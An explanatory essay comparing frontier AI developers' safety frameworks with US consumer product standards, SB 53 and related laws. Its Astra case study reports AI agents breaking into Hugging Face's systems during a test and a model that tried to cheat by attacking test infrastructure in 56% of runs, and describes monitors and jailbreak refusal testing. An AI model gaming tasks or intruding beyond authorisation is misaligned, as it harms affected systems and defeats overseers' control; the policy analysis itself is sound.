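# Mandatory rules and voluntary industry standards for frontier AI safety frameworks

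## What safety frameworks are and how product safety standards work

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, meaning risks of mass casualties or very large damage. The companies that publish them are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and each writes its own. This raises the questions of how far others can rely on these documents and what the law should add to them. American product safety law has dealt with similar questions for decades. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that works to reduce injuries from consumer goods, must by law prefer standards written in private committees to its own rules if those standards are good enough and enough of the industry follows them.

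### What a framework contains

Companies give their safety frameworks different names, such as Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" and OpenAI's "preparedness framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to describe what a framework should cover. A developer should explain how it looks for risks, how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk, which safeguards it will use, and who inside the company makes the decisions and checks them. An if-then rule links the measurements to the safeguards. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, a matching safeguard must be in place. A developer that cannot supply the safeguard should stop developing or deploying the model.

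OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical safety framework. It covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's capacity to speed up AI research). OpenAI includes an area only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be something people could not already cause with existing tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

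Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

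OpenAI's staff test the model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without them; OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts test models or safeguards when OpenAI thinks a case warrants it.

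### One threshold, from test result to safeguard

In 2026 a model crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which provides a full example of how the rule works. A model meets this threshold if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 no such standard existed, and OpenAI wrote that it had no model at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

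On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. This doubt was enough for the company to restrict Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthen the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitor every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

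Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while others had resumed in more secure environments. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly a fifth of that used to run the monitored models. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on its latest models. An incident that did not involve Astra also contributed to the pause. Other OpenAI models, running as agents in a cybersecurity test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

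OpenAI published the full finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version, and discovered and used two zero-days. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also chained several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold.

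The safeguards had to deal with both people misusing the model and the model acting without authority. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. To reduce unauthorised action, it used further training and monitors that can stop a task midway. It tested the training by giving both models extremely hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable under its framework. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI,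 *Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold clearly had some effect. It gave OpenAI a published standard to compare its test results with, and parts of Astra's development slowed down. But OpenAI had left the "then" half of the rule almost undefined. It decided what counted as a Critical safeguard only after it had a Critical model, and it also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. The 2025 text called for a halt, but OpenAI paused only some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether that honoured the commitment depends on when one considers the new standard to have existed. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

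### Where frameworks came from

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces safety frameworks to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. Anthropic had developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR published a general proposal for the whole industry the same month. OpenAI followed in December. The writer Holden Karnofsky later named the approach "if-then commitments" and argued that people who disagree about whether catastrophe is near can still agree on what to do if a model shows a given ability. He also expected voluntary frameworks to serve as prototypes for regulation.

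At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Eight of the twenty had not published a framework when Zhang and colleagues wrote. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks.

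Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar act that takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observed in February that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. Product safety law helps show why the word "voluntary" needs some care.

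### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Congress created the CPSC through the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. The agency is responsible for about 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. It had about 560 employees to cover them in 2017. Cars, food, drugs and firearms fall outside its remit. The original act did not mention voluntary standards. Congress gave the agency broad power to issue mandatory ones, which it regarded as "a necessary alternative to industry self regulation", according to *Commission Involvement in Voluntary Standards*, a 2006 Federal Register notice.

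In 1981 Congress turned the presumption around. Since then the CPSC has had to rely on a voluntary standard, and refrain from issuing its own, whenever two conditions hold. The test is in *Consumer product safety standards*, a section of the U.S. Code:

- the voluntary standard, if companies follow it, would remove the risk of injury or "adequately reduce" it; and
- enough of the industry will probably follow it to amount to "substantial compliance".

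Both conditions must hold, so the agency can still regulate if the standard is weak or if half the industry ignores it. Congress did not set a numerical threshold for "substantial" compliance.

The same amendment narrowed what a mandatory standard may contain. Before 1981 the CPSC could regulate a product's composition, design or construction. Now it may set only performance requirements and requirements for warnings and instructions. A performance requirement specifies a result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. *You Can Help*, a CPSC guide for consumers, gives the example of an office chair that must hold a specified weight, where the manufacturer can choose how to make it strong enough. Congress also added procedural steps that most federal agencies do not face when they write rules. By 2018 the CPSC had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the act, and according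 to the Congressional Research Service most of them dated from before 1981.

The CPSC remains involved when it relies on a voluntary standard. Under the procedures in the Federal Register notice, a team of the agency's engineers, epidemiologists, economists, lawyers and other specialists compares the standard with the known pattern of injuries, much as it would a draft rule of its own. If the standard is sound apart from a few gaps, the CPSC may wait and ask the committee to fill them. If no adequate standard exists, the agency can begin making a rule, but its first public notice must invite anyone to submit an existing standard or say they intend to write one. Under a 1990 law, once the CPSC has formally relied on a voluntary standard in place of a rule, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must tell the agency about products that fail to meet it.

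### How a committee writes a standard, and how a standard becomes law

Committees of volunteers write voluntary consensus standards. A standards organisation, such as ASTM International or Underwriters Laboratories (UL), hosts the committee, supplies its procedures and publishes the standard. According to the CPSC, engineers and managers from industry tend to do much of the work, alongside testing laboratories, consumer advocates, doctors, government staff and sometimes people the product has injured. The committee studies the injuries, drafts requirements and test methods, takes comments, and then votes. It must address any negative votes. Most committees meet two to four times a year.

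Under federal guidance, a consensus process must be open to anyone with an interest, and no single interest may dominate it. Members receive proper notice, time to review drafts and access to one another's objections, and they can appeal if the committee breaks its own procedures. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, so a manufacturer can lose a vote on a standard that its products must still meet if it wants to claim compliance. The CPSC says committees are typically faster than federal rulemaking, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they too can take several years.

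A voluntary standard has no legal force until the CPSC adopts it as a rule or Congress makes it mandatory by statute, and its text need not change when that happens. In 1990 Congress required automatic garage door openers to meet the UL standard against trapping people under the door. In 2008 it did the same with an ASTM standard for child-resistant caps on petrol cans. If ASTM revises its requirements for the caps, the revision becomes part of the federal rule unless the CPSC objects within 60 days. For cribs and other durable infant products, Congress told the CPSC to issue rules "substantially the same as" the voluntary standards, or stricter ones where those would further reduce injuries. Once a standard is mandatory, anyone who sells, distributes or imports a product that fails it breaks the law and risks civil and criminal penalties.

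### Who writes, who is bound, who checks

The garage door case shows that calling a standard "voluntary" conflates several questions. A private committee wrote that standard both before and after 1990, but who had to obey it and who could punish a breach changed. It is clearer to ask separately who writes a rule, whom it binds, and who checks compliance.

| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who is bound | Who checks |
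|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard | A committee of makers, consumers, testers and officials | No one by law; makers who choose to follow it | Testing and certification bodies; the CPSC monitors compliance where it relies on the standard |
| Mandatory standard | The CPSC or Congress, sometimes adopting a committee's text | Everyone who makes, imports or sells the product | The CPSC, with inspections, recalls and penalties |
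| Framework published by choice | The developer | The developer, by its own promise | The developer, and outside testers if it invites them |
| Framework required by law | The developer, on topics the law lists | Every developer above the law's threshold, each to its own text | The state, which can fine a developer for breaking its own framework |

A safety framework that a company publishes by choice and a consensus standard are both voluntary, but they differ in who decides what they say. A manufacturer on an ASTM committee has to persuade competitors, testers and consumer advocates, and cannot rewrite the standard alone the following year. OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework through the same internal process it uses to approve a release.

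When the law requires a firm to publish a safety framework, the firm still writes it. Scholars call this management-based regulation because the law requires the firm to have a plan and follow it, but doesn't dictate the plan's details. OpenAI now has both a legally required framework and a voluntary one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains in place and, according to OpenAI, includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

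## The case for leaving standards to industry

Some people think the law should add very little to the standards that industry writes. They usually still want an agency to collect data and keep the power to intervene, while engineers from industry decide what a product must do to be safe. American policy on consumer products has worked this way since 1981, and some AI companies have made similar arguments about their own technology.

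### Why Congress changed the law in 1981

Congress first expected the CPSC to deal with the worst hazards quickly by issuing federal standards for hundreds of product categories. According to Tablo's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, an unsigned essay that seems to date from the mid-1990s, each rule took two to five years or more, and some were out of date before the agency finished them. Commissioners had to make formal findings on the severity of the hazard, the number of people exposed, and the costs and benefits. The agency also looked foolish at times, spending its early years on products such as matchbooks and swimming pool slides and then losing in court over both.

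By 1981 reformers in Congress, with much of industry behind them, had concluded that voluntary standards took less time, cost less and were easier to amend. Manufacturers also expected more say over the content and fewer federal inspections and penalties. The essay is partisan, since its author wants Congress to consider dismantling the CPSC. But Ross Cheit, a public policy scholar, describes similar delays in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), which compares four pairs of public and private standards, covering woodstoves, gas space heaters, grain elevators and aircraft fire safety. The CPSC took two years to decide whether to act on a petition about woodstoves, and three more to write a fairly simple labelling rule.

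The CPSC still defends this preference on much the same grounds. It tells consumers that voluntary standards save public money and leave room for innovation, and that competitors cooperate on them because a good safety record raises confidence in the whole market. In August 2025 it withdrew proposed rules on table saws, off-highway vehicles and other products. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) reserves mandatory standards for hazards where they are "truly necessary". The agency later said that "effective industry standards" (CPSC, January 2026) already covered the off-highway vehicles. Consumer advocates called the withdrawals "politics and cruelty" (ConsumerAffairs, *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*) and predicted more amputations and poisonings.

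### Who understands the product

The people who make a product usually understand it better than the people who regulate it. In 1985 three of the CPSC's commissioners were lawyers and none were engineers. Cheit found that the agency drifted towards questions it could handle, such as the wording of warning labels, and left harder technical questions to industry even when they mattered more for safety. The agency also had to defend its rules before judges, and a staff member told Cheit, "We cannot go to court on engineering judgment." A private committee can rely on engineering judgement, so it sometimes goes further than an agency would. For example, the private standard for fire extinguishers on aircraft was stricter than the federal one.

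The Frontier Model Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* makes the same claim for AI. The Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and offers their "technical and operational expertise" as the basis for best practices and standards.

However, knowing how a product works is different from knowing how it injures people, and Cheit found that industry was bad at learning how injuries happened. UL collected newspaper clippings, which seldom explained the cause of an accident. The gas industry's reporting network passed only one report to a standards committee in 1985. Companies kept records of complaints but were reluctant to share them because they could help plaintiffs. The CPSC, meanwhile, gathered injury data from hospital emergency rooms every day.

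A defender of voluntary standards can reply that the agency should count the injuries and the engineers should write the standard. The 1981 amendments support this division of work, since they require the CPSC to give technical help to groups that write standards. This is a good answer for space heaters but a weaker one for AI, because AI developers hold both the technical knowledge and most of the evidence about dangerous behaviour, unless the law makes them report that evidence.

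Governments can also hire experts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball makes one of the fullest cases against a central AI regulator, but he does not count recruitment among government's special weaknesses, because the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired well.

### Who can revise a standard

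Revising a standard probably matters more than writing the first draft quickly. UL could write a provisional standard within weeks or months of receiving a new product, and it kept revising its standards as it tested more products. Federal agencies tended to treat each rule as their only chance. CPSC staff knew of several faults in the woodstove labelling rule but did not seriously consider amending it, because passing it had been so much work. Cheit argues that a lenient standard that engineers keep correcting may protect people better than a strict one that comes late and never changes.

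This argument appeals in the case of AI because, as Ball notes, developers already update their models almost weekly. Tests also become less useful over time, as OpenAI found with its exploit test for Astra.

But private committees aren't always quick. The National Fire Protection Association took longer than the federal aviation regulator to revise its standard for aircraft extinguishers, and one committee member described the process as "decisionmaking by town meeting". UL was fast because it made its money testing products and needed standards to test them against.

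A more serious problem is that anyone who can tighten a standard quickly can also loosen it quickly, and an AI developer, unlike a manufacturer on a consensus committee, can do so without an outsider's agreement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges "significant variation" in how companies implement their frameworks and wants to harmonise them, partly so that outsiders can compare companies' assurances. That would make the frameworks more like a committee standard, although the companies that support the Forum are the ones the standard would cover.

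### A small agency and thousands of products

By 1990 the CPSC had written about a dozen product safety standards, while UL had more than 500 in force. The CPSC has jurisdiction over more than 15,000 types of products (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*), and it says that writing every requirement itself would take many more experts and far more money.

This argument hardly applies to frontier AI, which comes from a small number of companies, though it is strong for products like cribs and office chairs. Ball grants this and says the law can keep track of those companies without a large new bureaucracy. He worries about money and politics. Both parties in Congress supported export controls on AI chips, yet the bureau that enforces them lacked funds and ran on outdated computer systems. An AI regulator could easily be neglected in the same way. That is a reason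 to expect little from an agency, but it doesn't show that companies would do better without one.

### What makes firms comply

The essay on Tablo attributes compliance to "competitiveness and the threat of liability suits". Cheit describes a firmer pressure from other businesses, which insist on compliance. Large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private standards into their purchase orders, and gas utilities generally refused to install or service uncertified appliances. Many cities also put UL standards into their building codes. People in the trade said that nobody could sell an electrical appliance in the United States without a UL listing.

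The pressure is much weaker where nobody plays this role. The fire association's liaison to its grain elevator committee could not name one organisation that used the committee's standard. Cheit judged that standard too weak to deal with the main danger, grain dust. Imports are also a problem for voluntary standards. Cheryl Falvey, a former general counsel of the CPSC, and Chaney write in *The Product Safety Eras Tour at ICPHSO* (2026) that reliance on voluntary standards "worked, until it didn't". Congress made toy standards mandatory after a wave of recalls in 2007, including recalls of toys with lead paint.

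Defenders of voluntary standards can fairly reply that mandatory standards have not solved the problem either. Falvey and Chaney also report a recent industry study in which, despite mandatory standards, 89% of products sampled from online marketplaces failed safety tests or had problems with their warnings or age labels. Some manufacturers nevertheless prefer a law. The makers of disposable lighters had almost finished a voluntary standard for child resistance when they abandoned it and pushed for a federal rule, because they feared cheap imports and conflicting state laws.

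Liability, too, can hurt standards as well as help them. Cheit found that standards-writers hesitated to improve a standard, because an injured person could cite the improvement as proof that the old version had been inadequate. They also avoided thinking too hard about misuse, since a company that had foreseen a misuse lost one of its defences in court. That is a problem for AI, because misuse is one of the main things a safety framework has to address. Customers are also a weaker check on catastrophic risk than on ordinary product defects, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. Ball still expects reputation to matter a great deal. Developers want to sell to large companies in regulated industries, so he thinks the reputation that comes with certification may matter far more to developers than an ordinary government fine.

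### Fixing immature methods in place

Agencies are more willing than private committees to require technology that nobody has properly tested. The federal aviation regulator went ahead with smoke detectors on aircraft despite doubts about whether household models would work there. UL, a private standards body, prefers to wait until a device is widely available, ideally from more than one supplier. *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* makes the related argument that the table saw proposal risked creating "a government-sanctioned monopoly".

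In July 2025 Anthropic applied the argument to AI in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, writing that rigid "government-imposed standards would be especially counterproductive" because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months. Ball gives the example of several proposed and enacted laws that identified frontier models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Those thresholds would have missed early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

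But waiting lets industry decide when a safety device is ready. Space heaters in Europe already used a sensor that responds to falling oxygen, but the American committee declined to require it. The CPSC did require it, and Cheit thinks the resulting rule was probably the best of the eight standards he studied. The law also now limits the CPSC to performance requirements, which removes much of the danger that a rule will lock in one design. But a performance requirement needs a reliable test, and tests for AI are still immature, so this premise is stronger for AI than for most consumer products.

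Anthropic still wanted the law to require transparency, and it later endorsed California's SB 53 for "preserving flexibility" in how developers carry out safety measures. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, goes further and calls for independent evaluation and for government authority to block dangerous deployments. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company no longer considers transparency sufficient, and cites the thousands of serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model discovered.

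### Private certifiers with a public licence

Ball wants neither an agency nor the developers themselves to write the rules. He proposes a market of private regulators, which would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private governance bodies. Each body must show technical and legal competence and independence from industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security. Developers decide whether to join one, and which.
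3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (a civil claim for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The body can also withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards.
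6. The commission periodically reviews each body and can revoke its licence, for example for ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model escaped from the developer's own test environment and committed the fraud, they could sue the developer as before.

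Ball thinks this protection is justified because tort law is a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. Nobody sues the telephone company over fraud committed by telephone. Without the protection, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first AI standards, one case at a time, and a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Plaintiffs would also tend to pursue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most to blame. Roughly half the money awarded in tort cases goes to legal fees and other costs.

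Ball wants several private bodies so that they compete on cost and try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI. Developers may simply choose the most lenient one. The shared penalty in the last step is meant to prevent this, since a careful developer would not want its legal protection to depend on a careless one. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument", and it may be too blunt. There are so few frontier developers that revoking one body's licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, which might make the commission hesitate. If developers pay for their own certification, a body with three clients will also find it hard to fail one of them. Ball suggests divestment rules and limits on staff from industry, which would reduce personal conflicts of interest but not the body's dependence on its clients' fees.

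The proposal is also in tension with the argument from product safety. In that argument, the fear of lawsuits helps make firms comply, whereas Ball offers relief from lawsuits as the reward for complying. Developers will want this relief only if they would otherwise face substantial liability. In that case, the public gives up something valuable and needs the audits to replace it. Ball is open to a weaker version, in which full protection covers only incidents below a limit such as $500 million in damage. Above that limit, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could prove otherwise. This version looks considerably better for catastrophic risk.

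### What the position predicts

If buyers, courts and reputation put enough pressure on firms, we would expect most of them to follow a sound voluntary standard without a government order, and injuries to fall about as much as under comparable mandatory rules. We would also expect committees to tighten their standards as evidence of harm accumulates, and mandatory rules to tend to arrive late, cost more than they are worth and outlast the technology they were written for. A committee's refusal to act on a known hazard would count against the position if a federal rule then reduced the injuries at a modest cost.

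For AI, the position implies that frameworks will grow more alike, that developers will follow them even when this delays a profitable release, and that a company that breaks its framework will lose customers or investors. The case for leaving standards to developers is much weaker if they loosen their commitments as their models approach the thresholds and lose little business as a result.

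## The case for requiring developers to publish and follow their own frameworks

Requiring developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does, is a compromise between leaving them alone and writing their rules for them. Supporters generally accept that developers understand their models better than officials do. They are less confident that customers, investors and reputation will hold a company to a promise that has become expensive to keep.

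### Regulating the plan

Safety law usually requires firms to use a particular device or method, or to achieve a result that an agency can measure. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines laws that intervene earlier, while a firm is studying its hazards and planning how to control them.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government should choose how to regulate based on what it can easily find out. If it can measure the harm, or something closely linked to it, it can set a performance requirement. If firms all work in much the same way and their technology is stable, it can identify a good method and require them all to use it. Requiring firms to write and follow their own plans makes most sense when the government can do neither.

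Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. A regulator can't measure safety by counting catastrophes that haven't happened, and a safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next. But the programmes in the article covered large numbers of very different sites, including more than 25,000 under a federal rule on chemical accidents, whereas there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could study each one closely.

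Food safety is one of the article's main examples. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to map their production on a flow chart, list what could contaminate the food at each stage, and find the points where they can remove or reduce the danger. The plant sets a limit for each point, records whether it stays within the limit, and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't. These limits and planned responses are quite similar to capability thresholds with matching safeguards. The US Department of Agriculture can inspect the plan and the records, but the plant chooses the limits.

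After the rule took effect, the share of meat samples with Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that other changes may explain part of that fall. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not finished analysing its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. The rule may well have made food safer, but having a plan was weak evidence that a plant had looked for all its hazards.

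Enforcing plans can also discourage firms from looking for improvements. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of planning itself. If there is also a 10% chance that the firm will discover an improvement that benefits only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the average value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer has a similar reason to avoid a test that might delay a release. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator who enforces plans must also be able to see how firms arrived at them, for instance by protecting whistleblowers, punishing false data and taking some measurements independently.

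Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Many such projects save money, which helps explain why firms would carry them out without being required to. Delaying a valuable model seldom saves a developer money, so requiring AI developers only to plan is probably not enough.

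### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a stricter version. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, drew on research that included interviews with more than 200 executives at fifty multinational companies. He thought companies were often better able than governments to police themselves, though not necessarily more willing. His model works as follows:

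1. The company writes safety rules that fit its own operations.
2. A government agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.
3. An internal compliance group enforces the rules. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.
4. The state can punish the company for breaking its own rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised version of the article in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*. Because each company can change its own rules quickly, the model suits risks that nobody can specify in advance. If researchers discovered that a chemical caused cancer, an agency might take years to write a single rule covering every industry that used it. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency would tell all the companies to tighten their own rules immediately, and the willing ones could follow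 their new rules while the agency argued with the rest.

SB 53 includes the first and last of these steps but leaves out government approval and a compliance director with a duty to report. Cost is a weak reason for leaving out approval. Coglianese and Lazer think early government review is most useful when nobody can define a good plan in advance and firms have reasons to hide what they find, but becomes too expensive when there are too many sites. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, and there are few developers. A better defence is that officials who cannot yet judge a framework would approve weak ones, and developers could then cite the approval as proof of safety.

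### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must have a framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses Dean Ball's complaint that such thresholds missed early reasoning models. By January 2027, and every year afterward, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

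A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
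- escape the control of its developer or user.

This sets a much lower bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

A developer must describe in its framework how it sets and tests capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response and internal governance. Finally, the developer must explain how it uses national, international and industry standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The legislature required a description of each topic but set no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it does very little outside testing.

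The other duties have deadlines:

- Each year, a large developer reviews its framework and updates it as appropriate.
- Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and a justification.
- When it releases a new model, or earlier, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
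- Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, any frontier developer reports it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only near miss on the list is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents would not have met this definition on its own.

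SB 53 relies heavily on employees to reveal what the reports leave out. A developer may not silence or punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections come closest to the independent check in Braithwaite's model, but they depend on employees choosing to report.

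### How a company's sentence becomes enforceable

The law turns a developer's promise into a legal duty. For example, a large developer's framework might include this sentence: "An outside laboratory will test every model above our biological threshold before release."

1. The developer must now do the test, because SB 53 requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.
2. The developer releases such a model without the test.
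3. Its release report must summarise the involvement of outside evaluators, so a reader may notice the omission. An employee could also tell the attorney general.
4. The attorney general sues. The state has to prove that the developer broke its own rule, but it doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt.
5. The developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation was.

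If the framework had promised only that outside experts would test models "where appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that testing was appropriate in this case, and the developer could produce experts who disagreed. A vaguer promise therefore carries less legal risk for the developer.

Braithwaite described the same problem in accounting. Many countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, and prosecutors struggled because defendants could easily find an eminent accountant to approve almost any practice. He wanted each company to write precise rules for itself, but this depended on an agency that could reject vague ones. California has given no agency that power over safety frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer add that vague criteria make it easier for firms to win over inspectors. But very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach,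 so some agencies keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that firms need not follow.

A developer has two other ways to reduce its exposure. It can remove an inconvenient promise before a release and publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later, when customers may already be using the model. Or it can keep its more demanding promises in a separate voluntary document. SB 53 partly addresses the second tactic by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which may include sincere promises that the developer later abandons.

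### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York later amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

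Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send their full frameworks to the regulator, but the public may see only a summary.

| Law or code | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
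| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | Follow a framework and send it to the regulator with a report on each model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, through its AI Office | For breaking the AI Act itself, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

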